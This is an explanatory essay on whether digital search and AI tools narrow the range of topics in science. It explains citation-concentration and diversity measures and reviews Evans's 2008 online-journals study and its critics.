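# Do digital search and AI tools narrow the focus of science? The evidence from papers and citations

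## How papers and citations are used to measure the breadth of science

Online journals, search engines and AI systems have changed how scientists find earlier work and analyse data. Researchers in bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications and the citations between them, study whether these tools have also narrowed the range of topics in science. A tool can help every scientist who uses it and still reduce the number of topics they study as a group. For example, a search engine that ranks the same good paper first for everyone saves each reader some time but also leads them all to the same paper.

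Two studies did most to make the question prominent. The sociologist James Evans reported in 2008 that as more journals came online, scholars cited fewer and newer papers. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues, including Evans, reported that scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers as those who do not, but that AI-augmented papers cover a narrower range of topics. They counted a paper as AI-augmented if a classifier judged from its title and abstract that it used AI methods. Other researchers have found no narrowing, or even broadening, in similar records. Some of the disagreement arises because there is no agreed measure of breadth.

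### What a citation database records

Eugene Garfield created the first citation index for science in 1963, covering 613 journals and 1.4 million citations. It grew into Web of Science, a subscription database that had almost no competitors until the publisher Elsevier launched Scopus in 2004. OpenAlex, a free alternative run by a nonprofit, followed in 2022 and supplied the 41.3 million papers used in the 2026 study. The database contained 271.3 million works in November 2025 (Borrego and Urbano, 2025, *OpenAlex*).

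For each work, OpenAlex lists the title, authors, source and date, along with the earlier works it cites and the later works that cite it. Many records are incomplete. Borrego and Urbano found that 40% lack an abstract, the starting point for most measures of topic, and 64% list no references. OpenAlex drops any reference to a document outside its index, whereas Web of Science and Scopus keep such references as secondary entries. For one set of 16.8 million recent publications, OpenAlex held 586 million references and Web of Science held 725 million. Some entries are also spurious. In three journals from one publisher, at least 9% of the references that investigators checked did not appear in the published articles.

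Databases can mistake one author for several. OpenAlex splits the work of the economist Claudia Goldin, the example on its own homepage, across three profiles, so a study that follows careers would count her as three people with shorter publication lists. Databases also differ in coverage. English-language work makes up about 75% of OpenAlex and 95% of Web of Science, according to a comparison cited in *Investigating Document Type, Language, Publication Year, and Author Count Discrepancies* (2025). A study that uses one of these databases therefore measures only the part of science that the database indexes.

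Even an error-free citation database would not record what scientists read but didn't cite, or which projects laboratories dropped. Citations are also weak evidence of influence. In 1980, Smith, an information retrieval researcher, studied how later work had used Vannevar Bush's 1945 essay "As We May Think" and found that many of the citing documents mentioned it only in passing.

### Citation concentration

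One group of measures is based on citation concentration, the degree to which citations go to a small share of papers or journals. Researchers commonly measure it in four ways.

The simplest citation measure is the share of a year's papers that are cited at least once within a fixed window, often two or five years. Another is the percentage of papers, starting with the most cited, needed to account for 80% of all citations. A smaller percentage means that citations are more concentrated. *The decline in the concentration of citations, 1900–2007* (Larivière, Gingras and Archambault, 2008) uses both measures.

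The Herfindahl index comes from economics, where US antitrust authorities use it to judge how far a few firms dominate a market. To apply it to papers, divide each paper's citations by the total to get its share *s*, square the shares, and add them up:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

If ten papers have equal citations, each has a share of 0.1, each squared share is 0.01, and the index, which is the sum of the squares, is 0.10. If one paper instead gets half the citations and the other nine split the rest equally, the leading paper contributes 0.25, the other nine together contribute about 0.03, and the index rises to about 0.28. Squaring gives the large shares most of the weight. If one paper gets every citation, the index is 1.

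The Gini coefficient, often used to measure income inequality, also measures how evenly citations are spread across papers. The calculation ranks papers from least to most cited and plots the cumulative share of citations against the cumulative share of papers. If all papers are cited equally, the plot is a straight diagonal line. The more unequal the citations, the further the curve falls below that diagonal, and the coefficient is twice the area between the curve and the diagonal. *Skewness of citation impact data and covariates of citation distributions* (2016), a study of Web of Science papers, uses a scale from 0, where all papers are cited equally, to 1, where a single paper receives all the citations.

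These measures respond to different things, as a few invented fields show:

| Field | Papers cited | Papers needed for 80% of citations | Herfindahl index | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 papers with 9 citations each | 100% | 80% | 0.10 | 0 |
| 10 papers, one with 45 citations and nine with 5 | 100% | 70% | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| 20 papers, ten with 9 citations and ten with none | 50% | 40% | 0.10 | 0.50 |
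| 20 papers with 9 citations each | 100% | 80% | 0.05 | 0 |

The share of papers cited does not change when one paper receives half the citations, as long as every other paper is still cited. If ten papers are cited equally, the Herfindahl index is 0.10 and the Gini coefficient is 0. Adding ten uncited papers leaves the Herfindahl index unchanged, because a share of zero adds nothing to the sum of squared shares, but raises the Gini coefficient to 0.50. Doubling the number of equally cited papers halves the Herfindahl index, even if no reader has become less selective.

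That last row points to a general problem with comparisons over time. Kim, Adolph and colleagues (2020) illustrate it with a simple example in *The Influence of Changing Marginals on Measures of Inequality in Scholarly Citations*. If a year produces 1,000 papers and later work makes only 500 citations to them, at most half the papers can be cited. With 1,000 citations, all of them could be, even if nobody's citation habits changed. They show that growth in the number of papers and citations also pushes the Gini coefficient and the Herfindahl index towards an apparently more even spread. The number of papers has grown for decades, so we should roughly expect a falling index even if scientists choose their references as they always did. They also point out that differently shaped distributions can produce the same index value.

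### Topical spread

Five hundred papers on a single protein would score as perfectly even on all of these measures if each had the same number of citations. Testing whether scientists are studying fewer subjects therefore requires a measure of what papers are about.

One approach is to sort papers into topics and compute the Shannon entropy of their distribution. If *p* is the fraction of papers in a topic, the entropy is the sum of −p ln p over all topics. Ten topics with equal numbers of papers give 2.30. If one topic takes half the papers and the other nine share the rest equally, entropy falls to 1.79, the same as for six topics of equal size. A high value indicates only breadth. *How Proposal Novelty, Topical Diversity, and Theory-Practice Balance Shape Scholarly Outcomes* (2026), which applies entropy to proposals for education research, does not treat a diverse proposal as inherently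 more rigorous or innovative than a specialised one.

Entropy depends on how someone drew the topic boundaries, but researchers can measure breadth without such boundaries by using embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model assigns to a text, with similar lists for texts on similar subjects. The model that Hao and colleagues used turns each paper's title and abstract into 768 numbers, which serve as the paper's coordinates. Researchers can then calculate the average distance between pairs of papers, or the knowledge extent, which is the largest distance from any paper in a sample to the sample's average position.

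Average distance can also be calculated from the words in papers. In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) compare the word frequencies of two papers on a scale from 0 (full overlap) to 1 (no overlap). Two papers picked at random hardly overlap, so the averages are close to 1 and any change shows only in the decimal places.

Different measures of spread can rank the same fields differently. For example, if papers are points on a line from 0 to 10, one field might have four papers at 0 and one at 10, while another has papers at 0, 2.5, 5, 7.5 and 10. The average distance between pairs is 4 in the first field and 5 in the second, so the second is broader by that measure. But knowledge extent, the largest distance from a field's average position to any of its papers, is 8 in the first field and 5 in the second, because the first field's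 single outlier is so far from its other papers.

Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, catalogue 21 embedding-based measures of diversity and report that they can give substantially different scores on the same data. The paper divides diversity into three components: variety (the number of categories), balance (how evenly items are spread across them) and disparity (how different the categories are from one another). Entropy over topics reflects variety and balance but not disparity, so papers spread evenly across five branches of cancer research score the same as papers spread evenly across five unrelated sciences. In tests that varied one component at a time, average pairwise distance, the most common measure, did worse than several alternatives on all three. A claim that science has narrowed by some percentage therefore means little unless the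 reader knows which measure was used.

### What a comparison can show

Even a good measure needs a comparison, and the choice of comparison settles what a study can conclude.

A trend over time cannot by itself show whether a tool made citations more or less concentrated, because since the 1990s the number of papers has also grown and journals have gone online. Larivière and colleagues followed citations across more than a century, but they acknowledge that their data do not record whether a paper was available online, so the trend they report cannot show the effect of online access. Isolating a tool's effect requires an estimate of what would have happened without it (the counterfactual).

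Researchers cannot directly observe a digital tool's effect on the breadth of science, so they estimate it. With fixed effects, they compare each journal, field or author only with itself over time. This removes the influence of constant traits, such as a journal's long-standing pattern of lopsided citations, but other changes in the year the tool arrives can still affect the result.

Difference-in-differences compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the share of papers cited falls from 60% to 55% in journals that go online, and from 58% to 57% in journals that stay in print. The share fell by five percentage points in the online journals and one in the print journals, so the estimated effect of going online is a drop of four percentage points. This estimate relies on the assumption that the share would have changed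 by the same amount in both groups if no journals had gone online.

The most common problem with such comparisons is selection. Users and non-users of a tool may have differed before the users adopted it, and that earlier difference may explain their different results. For example, a well-funded laboratory may publish more than its neighbours and also be the first to hire someone who can train a neural network. Comparing scientists with their own earlier records removes the effect of differences that stay constant, but it does not help when a scientist takes up AI in the same year that a large grant arrives.

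A difference between two groups of papers also doesn't show that science as a whole has changed. Hao and colleagues identified 310,957 AI-augmented papers, or 0.75% of their sample, and compared them with the rest. The AI-augmented papers could cover fewer topics than the rest without reducing the range of topics that science covers. That range would shrink only if they displaced work on other topics that nobody else would do. The comparison doesn't show whether they displace such work or simply add to it.

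Finally, each author's breadth can rise while the breadth of all authors together falls. Suppose one ecologist reads about coral and algae, and another about glaciers and permafrost. After adopting the same search tool, both read about coral, glaciers and sea-level rise. Each now covers three subjects instead of two and can accurately report that the tool broadened their reading, but together they cover three subjects instead of four.

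*Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall* (Fleder and Hosanagar, 2008) analyzes this possibility for systems that recommend products to online shoppers. Such systems can push each person towards new products while pushing similar people towards the same ones. *Recent Advances in Diversified Recommendation* (2019) describes the extreme case, in which a system offers every user the same five distinct items. Each user's list is varied, but only five items from the whole catalogue are ever recommended.

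For scientists, the equivalent is the gap between the variety within each author's reference lists and the variety in everyone's lists pooled together. Results can also depend on whether a study compares people at one point in time or follows them over time. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, simulated shoppers and music listeners using real purchase and listening records. At the end of the simulation, users who followed recommendations more often could appear to have more varied consumption than those who followed them less. But when the researchers held the rate of following fixed and tracked users over time, each user's variety shrank under every recommendation system they tried.

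## The 2008 study of online journals and citations

During a lecture on industry funding of research, a student asked James Evans of the University of Chicago how the internet had shaped science, according to the university's press release, *Electronic Research Publications* (2008). Evans had no ready answer, and the research he then looked up was mostly about how much faster and more widely scientists could now search. *Electronic Publication and the Narrowing of Science and Scholarship* (Evans, 2008), published in *Science* that July, examined what they went on to cite. Besides the shift towards fewer and newer papers, it reported that online access made citations more concentrated.

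### Matching citations to online journals

Evans took his citations from the indexes behind Web of Science, which then covered the 6,000 most cited journals and went back to 1945. Almost every journal had one to three subject labels from a list of 300, such as "ornithology" or "condensed matter physics". He used these labels to study whole subfields as well as single journals.

The indexes do not record whether a journal was online, so Evans used Fulltext Sources Online, a directory that its publisher began issuing twice a year in 1998. The January 2004 edition listed more than 21,000 periodicals, the services that carried each one online and the dates they covered, according to Information Today, Inc.'s *Fulltext Sources Online's Latest Edition Now Available From Information Today, Inc* (2004). Subscribers also received a list of periodicals with free archives. He could therefore separate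 commercial access, through a paid service such as EBSCO or LexisNexis, from free access on a journal's own website.

He joined the two sources by ISSN, the standard serial number of a journal. This gave him 26.0 million articles in journals that came online by 2006 and 8.1 million more articles that cited them, which together make up the 34 million reported in the paper's abstract.

Most of this literature was offline for most of the period. The average depth of online access was only 1.85 years of issues, partly because the data start decades before the web. The standard deviation was 5 years and the maximum was more than 60. Many issues from the 1940s, 1950s and 1960s came online only in 2004 and 2005, the last two years of the study. Evans matched each year's citations to the online access available the year before, so he had only one year of citations for measuring the effect of archives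 that opened in 2004, and none for those that opened in 2005.

### Comparing each journal with itself

Evans used fixed-effects models to test whether the citations to a journal or subfield changed as more issues went online. For each journal and year, he measured the average age of the citations, the number of distinct articles cited, and the Herfindahl index of citations across those articles. For subfields, he also counted the distinct journals cited. The main results cover citations to work from the previous 20 years, so the analysis starts in 1965, 20 years after the data begin.

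The models control for a steady trend over time with a count of years. They also control for average article length and average number of references, in case authors were citing less old work simply because articles had become shorter, with less room for references.

Evans also controlled for changes in subject. If a field takes up a newly discovered molecule, its papers will cite recent work however their authors search. To account for this, he estimated the age of the words in article titles, giving most weight to distinctive terms such as "microRNA", less to broad ones such as "gene", and almost none to words such as "the". Articles with older title terms tended to cite older work, so the control did capture some of the effect of subject. But he used it only in the models of citation age, not in those of the number of articles cited or the concentration of citations.

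The control for time is also weak. Evans used a count of years, which can only capture a straight-line trend, and fitted one common trend to all journals. If the growth in a journal's citations slowed after 1998 for a reason unrelated to online access, some of the slowdown would be attributed in the model to whatever else was changing then, including online access. The economists McCabe and Snyder (2015), in *Does Online Availability Increase Citations?*, argued that this kind of specification probably biases the estimates. They also noted that Evans did not use robust standard errors, which help to avoid overstating the precision of an estimate when errors are uneven or related to one another.

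### Newer articles

Citations in the sample pointed to articles that were 5.6 years old on average. For each additional year of issues available online, both commercially and for free, the average age fell by 0.088 years, or about a month. Fifteen more years of issues online would therefore lower the average by 1.3 years, to about 4.3. Evans found the same pattern within subfields, with wider margins of error.

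Evans claims that online access kept citation age lower than it would otherwise have been, not that references were getting newer over the period. The coefficient on the count of years was positive in every one of these models, so citation age rose over time when the other variables were held constant.

### Fewer distinct articles

Authors cited more distinct articles each year from 1965 to 2005, as science grew and the indexes covered more of it. But Evans estimated that the number would have been higher if journals had stayed in print only. His press release said that fewer articles were cited as more issues came online, which readers could easily mistake for an observed decline.

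The average journal had 632 distinct articles cited each year. Each additional year of issues available free online was associated with 14% fewer distinct articles cited. Several reports omitted that these issues were free. For example, Research Information's *Online access changes citation patterns* gave 14% as the effect of each additional year of back issues that a journal posted online.

Evans also worked out what five more years of both free and commercial access would imply for an average journal and an average subfield:

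| What authors cite in a year | Before | With five more years online | Equivalent fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct articles in a journal | 600 | 200 | 20% |
| Distinct articles in a subfield | 25,000 | 15,000 | 10% |
| Distinct journals in a subfield | 19 | 16 | 3% |

The yearly figures in the last column follow from the way the model works. It estimates a ratio for each extra year, and the ratios multiply. A fall from 600 to 200 leaves one third of the articles after five years, and the fifth root of one third is about 0.80, so each year removes about 20% of what remains:

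600 → 482 → 387 → 310 → 249 → 200

Free access alone leaves 86% of the articles each year, and the two kinds of access together leave 80%. Commercial access alone must therefore leave about 93%, since 0.86 × 0.93 ≈ 0.80. Free access thus had about twice the effect of commercial access on this measure, a 14% reduction compared with about 7%.

The fall to 200 is better read as an illustration of the model's slope than as a prediction for the average journal, which is how *The Economist* presented it in a passage that Open Access News' *Online researchers have access to more articles but cite fewer* (2008) reprinted. At 20% a year, a journal that put 30 years of issues online would go from 600 cited articles to fewer than one, and some journals in the data had twice that many years online. The percentage must therefore shrink as archives get deeper, so an estimate from a period when most archives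 were shallow is weak evidence of what happens when a journal's whole run is available.

Evans also repeated the analysis for periods from 1 to 30 years before the citing article. The number of distinct articles cited fell most for the newest work. One more year online was associated with a 9% drop for articles from the previous year, compared with 7% when he counted the previous 20 or 30 years. So authors were not making up for a narrower range of older citations by citing a wider range of recent articles.

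Total citations can rise even when fewer distinct articles are cited. In a follow-up study of 26 million articles, Evans and Jacob Reimer estimated that commercial online access raised citations by 40% and free access raised them by 8%, according to the review *Studies on access* (2009).

According to *Electronic Research Publications*, the tendency to cite fewer articles was strongest in the life sciences and less noticeable in business and law. The shift towards newer work was strongest in the social sciences and humanities.

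### Higher concentration, with an exception

The Herfindahl index for articles within a journal averaged 0.088 (the match with the 0.088 years above is a coincidence). Evans estimated that ten more years of commercial access would raise it to 0.105, an increase of nearly 20%. The number of equally cited articles that would give the same index is 1 divided by the index, so it would fall from about 11 to between 9 and 10.

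The estimated increase is modest compared with the differences among journals. The index ran from 0.00009 to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.195, more than ten times the increase. Evans described the values as approximately normally distributed, but a normal distribution with this average and standard deviation would have about a third of its values below zero, and a Herfindahl index cannot be negative. A few journals with hardly any cited articles must have pulled the average up to 0.088, while most scored well below it, so the "average journal" in this calculation is not typical.

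Commercial access raised the concentration of citations on every measure. Free access slightly lowered it among the articles within a journal, but raised it marginally among the articles in a subfield and substantially among the journals in a subfield.

The first of these results is awkward for Evans's argument, because free access also went with 14% fewer distinct articles cited. When some articles drop out and nothing else changes, the index rises, so it can fall only if citations to the remaining articles become more even. For example, if one of ten articles has half the citations and the others share the rest equally, the index is 0.28, as before. If two of the less-cited articles drop out and the top article's share falls to 40%, the index falls to 0.21. Authors then cite fewer articles but concentrate less on the most popular one. If online readers were converging on the articles that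 everyone else cites, the top article's share should have grown.

Because the results were similar overall, Evans concluded that online access changes citation in the same way whatever its source. Bill Hooker, whose analysis Open Access News excerpted, thought commercial access in particular might be the cause. As journal prices rose, libraries cancelled subscriptions and kept the titles they considered essential, which could concentrate citations without any change in how people search. This explanation would fit the results on concentration, but it fits the results on the number of distinct articles less well, because free access had the larger effect on that number. Hooker attributed this larger effect to the much smaller amount of literature available for free.

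### From browsing to searching

Evans's explanation starts with how libraries arrange print journals, which is by title and date. The main index to each issue lists titles and authors. Readers often cannot tell from a title what an article contains, so they have to open the volume and look. As they do, they see articles on other subjects and from other years, and may cite some of them.

An online archive lets researchers search the titles and abstracts of all its journals at once, and sometimes the full text, instead of browsing printed issues. They can then sort the results by relevance or date. A reader looking for papers on one enzyme can find them without seeing the articles that happened to be printed alongside. Evans thought this made it easier to avoid older and less relevant work.

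Links also influence what scientists cite. A reader who finds one useful paper can click through to the papers it cites and quickly learn which earlier work the field considers important. Scientists treat other people's citations as a sign of quality when choosing what to cite. As more of them do so, small and nearly random differences in early attention can grow into large ones, a winner-take-all process that also occurs outside science. Work that does not catch on quickly is then likely to be forgotten. In the press release, Evans compared such work to a film that cinemas drop because nobody saw it on the first weekend.

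Evans concluded that "one of the chief values of print library research is poor indexing". Print indexes were so bad at directing readers to exactly what they wanted that readers also came across other material. This effect was unintended, but Evans suspected that it had helped connect different areas of science.

### What the study measured and what it inferred

The 34 million records do not show how authors found the articles they cited. Evans measured how many years of a journal's issues were online and what authors cited afterwards. His account of browsing, searching and following links is an interpretation based on other people's studies of library use. One of these, *Use and Users of Electronic Library Resources* (Tenopir, 2003), reviewed more than 200 publications and found that experts browsed a few core journals to keep up with their field, searched databases by topic for most other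 purposes, and used links to find related articles. This is good evidence that scientists were searching and following links, but it does not establish that these habits changed what they cited.

Carol Tenopir and Donald King soon questioned this interpretation, using their own surveys of American university scientists. They agreed that the share of reading that came from browsing had fallen, but said the amount had not. Scientists found about 88 articles a year by browsing in 1977 and 95 in 2005, while the number they found by searching rose from 17 to 78. The number of journals from which a scientist read at least one article also rose, from 13 to 33.

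The surveys fit even less well with the idea that searching steers people away from old work. In 2005, respondents had found 53% of the articles published that year by browsing. They had found 47% of articles published before 1996 through citations in other articles and 33% through searching. *On the Shoulders of Giants* (Verstak, Acharya and colleagues, 2014) describes a study of web logs from a group of Ohio libraries, which similarly found that readers who arrived from a search service were far more likely to view older articles than those who arrived by browsing.

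These findings count more against the proposed mechanism than against the citation results. People read many articles they never cite, and Tenopir and King themselves concluded that reading had broadened while citation narrowed. A 2005 survey also cannot show how often scientists in the 1970s came across old papers while leafing through bound volumes.

Even if online searching did reduce the number of articles cited, this could have been an improvement. Harnad (2008), in *Are Online and Free Online Access Broadening or Narrowing Research?*, suggested that authors had previously cited whatever their libraries could afford, sometimes after reading only the abstract. Once they could see everything, they could leave out the weaker papers. He accepted that some of them were also following the crowd, but thought better selection explained more of the decline. The information scientist Phil Davis,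 writing for The Scholarly Kitchen, thought that ranking and linking tools were producing herd behaviour, but that the result might be a more efficient literature. We cannot tell from Evans's data whether the narrowing was an improvement, because a worthless article and a neglected discovery count equally when they drop out of the reference lists.

### When a journal counts as online

Evans's estimates also depend on knowing when authors gained access to each journal, which the directory records imperfectly. McCabe and Snyder checked it while compiling their own records of online access from publishers and archived web pages. Journals had begun posting full text in 1995, but the directory had no data for the first few years. Some of its later dates were wrong, and it left out important channels, including JSTOR, a large digital archive of back issues. A journal whose old volumes were available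 only through JSTOR would appear in Evans's data as print only, even though its readers could search decades of it online. Random errors in the dates would tend to make the estimated effects too small, but the missing archives are not random, so the direction of the overall error is unclear.

The measure also counts authors as having access to any journal listed in the directory, even if their university had no subscription. The measure is even rougher for subfields, because Evans counted the years from when the first journal in the subfield became available online, regardless of how many others were still only in print.

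Finally, Evans assumed that authors drafted their papers the year before publication. Some papers take much longer to write, review and print, so their reference lists may date from before the journal went online. Tenopir expected the trend to look different within a few years, once citations reflected the recently opened archives. Larivière and colleagues, who found that references were getting older and citations less concentrated, also objected to how Evans handled these delays.

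## Citation counts that pointed the other way

In September 2008, two months after Evans's paper appeared, Larivière and colleagues released an analysis that reached the opposite conclusion. They had followed citations to more than 27 million papers published since 1900, and found that the citations were spreading over a growing share of the literature. The two sides argued in the letters pages of *Science* the following January, but they were partly addressing different questions. The critics were describing how citations had changed over time, while Evans was estimating how much of a difference online access had made.

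### A century of citations

The 27 million papers came from Web of Science. About 12.7 million were in medicine, 11 million in natural science and engineering, 2.5 million in the social sciences and 0.9 million in the humanities. Larivière and colleagues matched the papers against 615 million references and left out first authors' citations of their own work. They counted only citations that arrived within two or five years of publication, because older papers have had more time to collect them.

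They used three measures: the share of papers with at least one citation, the share of papers needed to account for 80% of citations (and for 20% and 50%), and the Herfindahl index. With the two-year window, the results for three of the four fields were:

| Field | Papers needed for 80% of citations, 1990 | Papers needed for 80% of citations, 2005 | Papers with at least one citation, 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
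| Medicine | 24% | 33% | 80% |
| Natural science and engineering | 23% | 28% | 60% |
| Social sciences | 19% | 28% | 55% |

It took a third of the medical papers from 2005 to account for 80% of the citations, up from a quarter in 1990. The humanities showed no trend. In 2005, 7% of humanities papers accounted for 80% of citations, probably because humanities scholars mostly cite books.

In medicine and natural science, citations became more concentrated from the 1960s until about 1990, and only then began to disperse. Journals began posting full text online in 1995, so online access cannot have started the dispersal, though it may have affected it later.

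The Herfindahl index also fell, and because Evans had used the same index, this looked like the most direct contradiction of his results. It is actually the weakest of the three pieces of evidence, because, as noted earlier, the index falls by itself as a literature grows. This holds for unevenly cited papers too: adding an identical second set of papers to the ten-paper field with an index of 0.28 halves the index to 0.14. In general,

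H = (1 + CV²) / n

where *n* is the number of papers and CV is the standard deviation of citations per paper divided by the average. If citations stay exactly as uneven as before, CV does not change, and the index halves each time the number of papers doubles. The index rose during both world wars, when scientists published less. Larivière and colleagues themselves called it "highly sensitive" to the number of competing papers and said that its long fall reflected the growth of the literature.

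Doubling the field in this way leaves the 80% measure unchanged, but the measure can still drift when citations are scarce. Citations come in whole numbers, so many papers then get none by chance. To see how much of the trend such effects could explain, Kim and colleagues simulated papers in four tiers: the top 1%, the next 9%, the next 20% and the remaining 70%. A paper in one tier was always four times as likely to attract a citation as a paper in the tier below. Only the numbers of papers and citations changed from year to year, following the real totals for 1996 to 2014. The simulated citations appeared to spread out much as the real ones had, even though the underlying inequality was fixed.

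Kim and colleagues then corrected the real data by sampling each later year down to the number of papers and citations in 1996. Most of the apparent dispersal disappeared. The main exception was health, where the 80% measure needed little correction and citations spread out until about 2005. The table's figures for medicine are therefore more trustworthy than those for the social sciences. There is no corrected figure for natural science and engineering as a whole, because Kim and colleagues covered only mathematics and computer science from that group. Both their study and the one it corrects test a trend.

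Larivière and colleagues admitted that their data left out online availability. They still argued that Evans's result was "either a marginal phenomenon or an artefact", because most journals were now online and citations were becoming less concentrated. Evans soon pointed out that this conclusion doesn't follow.

### The exchange in *Science*

Gingras, Larivière and Archambault (2009), in *Literature Citations in the Internet Era*, repeated the findings on concentration and added evidence about the age of references. The median age had risen from 4.5 years in 1955 to more than 7 in 2004 in science and engineering, and from 4.5 to 5.5 in medicine. In the fields that had been online the longest, such as nuclear physics and astrophysics, references got newer for some years in the 1990s and then older from 2000 to 2007, so they thought Evans had observed a temporary trend.

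Evans replied that he had acknowledged the historical trend in his paper and was "relieved" that his critics found it too. He had controlled for the year in his models and tested whether references became newer and narrower "than would have occurred had they not gone online". He also rejected the comparison with physics. Funding and growth had been slower there than in biology, he argued, which would make older work relatively more important whether or not the journals were online. For that reason, he had compared each journal and subfield only with itself.

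Both sides can be right because they make different comparisons. Suppose authors cite 600 distinct articles from a journal in one year and 900 some years later, after the journal has gone online. Gingras and colleagues would report a rise of 300, or 50%. If authors would have cited 1,000 had the journal stayed print-only, Evans would report a loss of 100, or 10%.

The 900 can be counted directly, but the 1,000 is a model's estimate of the figure without online access. If the true figure were 850, going online would have added 50 articles, and the observed rise from 600 to 900 would be the same. Whether going online raised or lowered the number therefore depends entirely on how the figure without online access is estimated, and Evans's estimate relied on one straight-line trend for all journals.

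The trend does put some limit on how large a negative effect could be. In Evans's illustration, five more years of free and commercial access would cut the number of distinct articles cited by two-thirds. For a journal's number to rise at all over those years, it would have had to more than triple without online access. I find that hard to believe when literatures were growing by a few per cent a year.

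Verstak and colleagues found that the number of articles published per year almost tripled from 1990 to 2013. The trend could still be consistent with a small negative effect.

### Whether narrowing might be efficient

Other letter writers in the same issue did not dispute Evans's numbers but questioned whether narrowing was bad. K. Brad Wray, a philosopher of science, compared science to natural selection, saying that few papers affect later work, just as few offspring in some species reproduce. If scientists now cite fewer papers, they may be spending less time on literature that has little to do with their research.

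Von Bartheld and colleagues, three neuroscientists and biologists, argued that authors who know more of the literature can choose more fitting references, and so may need fewer. They also objected to Evans's inference that narrower citation leads to faster consensus. An author may cite a paper to confirm it, refute it, give background or borrow a technical detail, and citation indexes do not record which. Evans therefore could not know whether authors who cite narrowly are more likely to agree with the prevailing view. To find out, someone would have to classify the citations by purpose.

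Evans answered that nobody had shown that online access improves researchers' judgement, but that it does expose them more to what other people consider important, through links and ranked search results. He pointed to research on other markets, where the most popular products take a disproportionate share of attention as the market grows, copying gets cheaper and buyers see more of each other's choices. All three conditions apply to online articles. He agreed that his counts ignored the purpose of a reference, but said that classifying references would not be enough, because authors often mention an idea without citing anyone. He wanted researchers to analyse the statements in the articles. One such analysis, of millions of statements about molecular interactions, had given him reason to doubt that questions settled quickly are settled correctly.

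This evidence shows how attention can concentrate on popular papers, but it doesn't show that the neglected papers deserved more. Wray's analogy, in turn, gives no reason to think that the papers dropping out are the weak ones.

Hanne Andersen, of the University of Aarhus, suggested that whether a narrow focus helps depends on the state of the field. Andersen drew on the historian Thomas Kuhn, who distinguished "normal science", in which researchers work out the details of an accepted theory, from revolutions, in which one theory replaces another. While a theory is working, a narrow focus helps researchers fit it more closely to observations and keeps them from abandoning it too early. Once results accumulate that the theory cannot explain, a narrow focus holds the field back, because researchers need to pursue several approaches at once.

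Evans agreed about the unsettled phases but doubted that narrowing helps even in the settled ones. Working out a theory can take generations and depends on details scattered across a huge number of papers. In molecular biology, he noted, researchers had published an estimated one billion molecular interactions in 25 years, far more than anyone could read. If online search makes scientists forget older papers sooner, some of the details that normal science needs will be lost. He did not expect anyone to go back to print libraries, but he hoped computers would extract claims from papers, compare them and link them, instead of only ranking the papers.

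### A test of the effect in economics

To test the effect directly, McCabe and Snyder followed citations made between 1980 and 2005 to nearly 260,000 articles in 100 leading economics and business journals. They used their own records of when each volume went online and through which service.

Their method depends on volumes of different ages going online together. In 1996 JSTOR posted the *American Economic Review* for 1956 to 1989 all at once, when the 1956 volume was 40 years old and the 1957 volume was 39. The 1956 volume's citations at age 39, when it was still only in print, suggest how many the 1957 volume would have received at that age without JSTOR. Journals that joined JSTOR later, or never, show what else was changing in 1996. The method assumes that neighbouring volumes of a journal age in similar ways.

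Without a control for journal quality, online access appeared to increase citations by nearly 300%, because better journals were more likely to have gone online. McCabe and Snyder then compared each volume's citations before and after it went online, allowing for the volume's age and general trends in citation. The typical estimated increase fell to about 1% at most, and no estimate differed reliably from zero.

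They also tried the controls Evans and Reimer had used in their follow-up study. With these, online access seemed to raise citations to the newest articles by 33% and lower citations to some older ones by as much as 19%. Almost all of this effect vanished when they added the full controls for age and time. A model without those full controls would make online access appear to move citations from old articles to new ones, which is the shift Evans had reported. His 2008 model was built somewhat differently, so this does not prove that the same fault produced his result, but it makes that result much less secure.

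The average effect was zero, but doubling JSTOR subscriptions raised citations by about 10%. Where JSTOR was the only online source, the increase was 17% for articles from 1956 to 1965 and about 4% for those from 1986 to 1995. Older articles had the most to gain because their print volumes had been the hardest to get, often because libraries kept them in remote storage. The archive of older volumes on ScienceDirect, the publisher Elsevier's own service, opened about five years after JSTOR and had no measurable effect.

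McCabe and Snyder sorted each volume's articles into five groups by their early citations and measured JSTOR's effect on their later citations. Both popular and obscure articles gained, although the estimates for the least-cited group were too noisy to support a firm conclusion. They also measured the share of a volume's articles cited at least once in a given year, which averaged 21%. Doubling JSTOR subscriptions raised that share by about 18% of its previous level for the oldest volumes and by less for newer ones, with no effect on volumes published after 1995. In this study, online access led researchers to cite older work and more distinct articles, the reverse of both of Evans's findings.

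These are the best-controlled results on the question, but they come from prominent journals in two related fields. McCabe and Snyder found similar increases in total citations when they repeated the JSTOR analysis for history and biology, but they did not report whether citations in those fields became broader. Their data end in 2005, about a year after Google Scholar appeared. The study tested the effect of online access to old articles rather than the effect of search engines ranking them.

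### Older articles and lesser journals

In late 2014, researchers at Google published two studies that test citation trends further into the period of ranked search. Google has an interest in the answer, since Google Scholar is one of the services that could have caused those trends.

Acharya, Verstak and colleagues (2014), in *Rise of the Rest*, defined the ten most-cited journals in each of 261 subject categories as elite, updating the list every year. Other journals received 27% of citations in 1995 and 47% in 2013. In the median category, they published 149 of the year's 1,000 most-cited papers in 1995 and 245 in 2013. Larivière, Lozano and Gingras had reported a similar shift in *Are elite journals declining?* (2013), although the traditional elite journals still had the highest citation impact.

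Part of the rise may come from how Acharya and colleagues defined the elite, as ten journals per category regardless of the category's size. If a category has 20 equally cited journals, the ten outside the elite get half the citations. If the category grows to 40, the 30 outside get three quarters, even if no one reads more widely. The sample also included only journals that published at least 100 articles between 2009 and 2013. Minor journals that had closed by then are missing from the 1995 figures, which probably makes the non-elite share for that year too low and the growth too large.

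In their companion study, Verstak and colleagues found that 36% of citations in 2013 went to articles at least ten years old, up from about 28% in 1990. The share rose in 231 of the 261 categories, and it rose about twice as much between 2002 and 2013 as between 1990 and 2001. *Reviving the past* (Martín-Martín, Orduña-Malea and colleagues, 2015) found much the same growth using a different data source and different measures.

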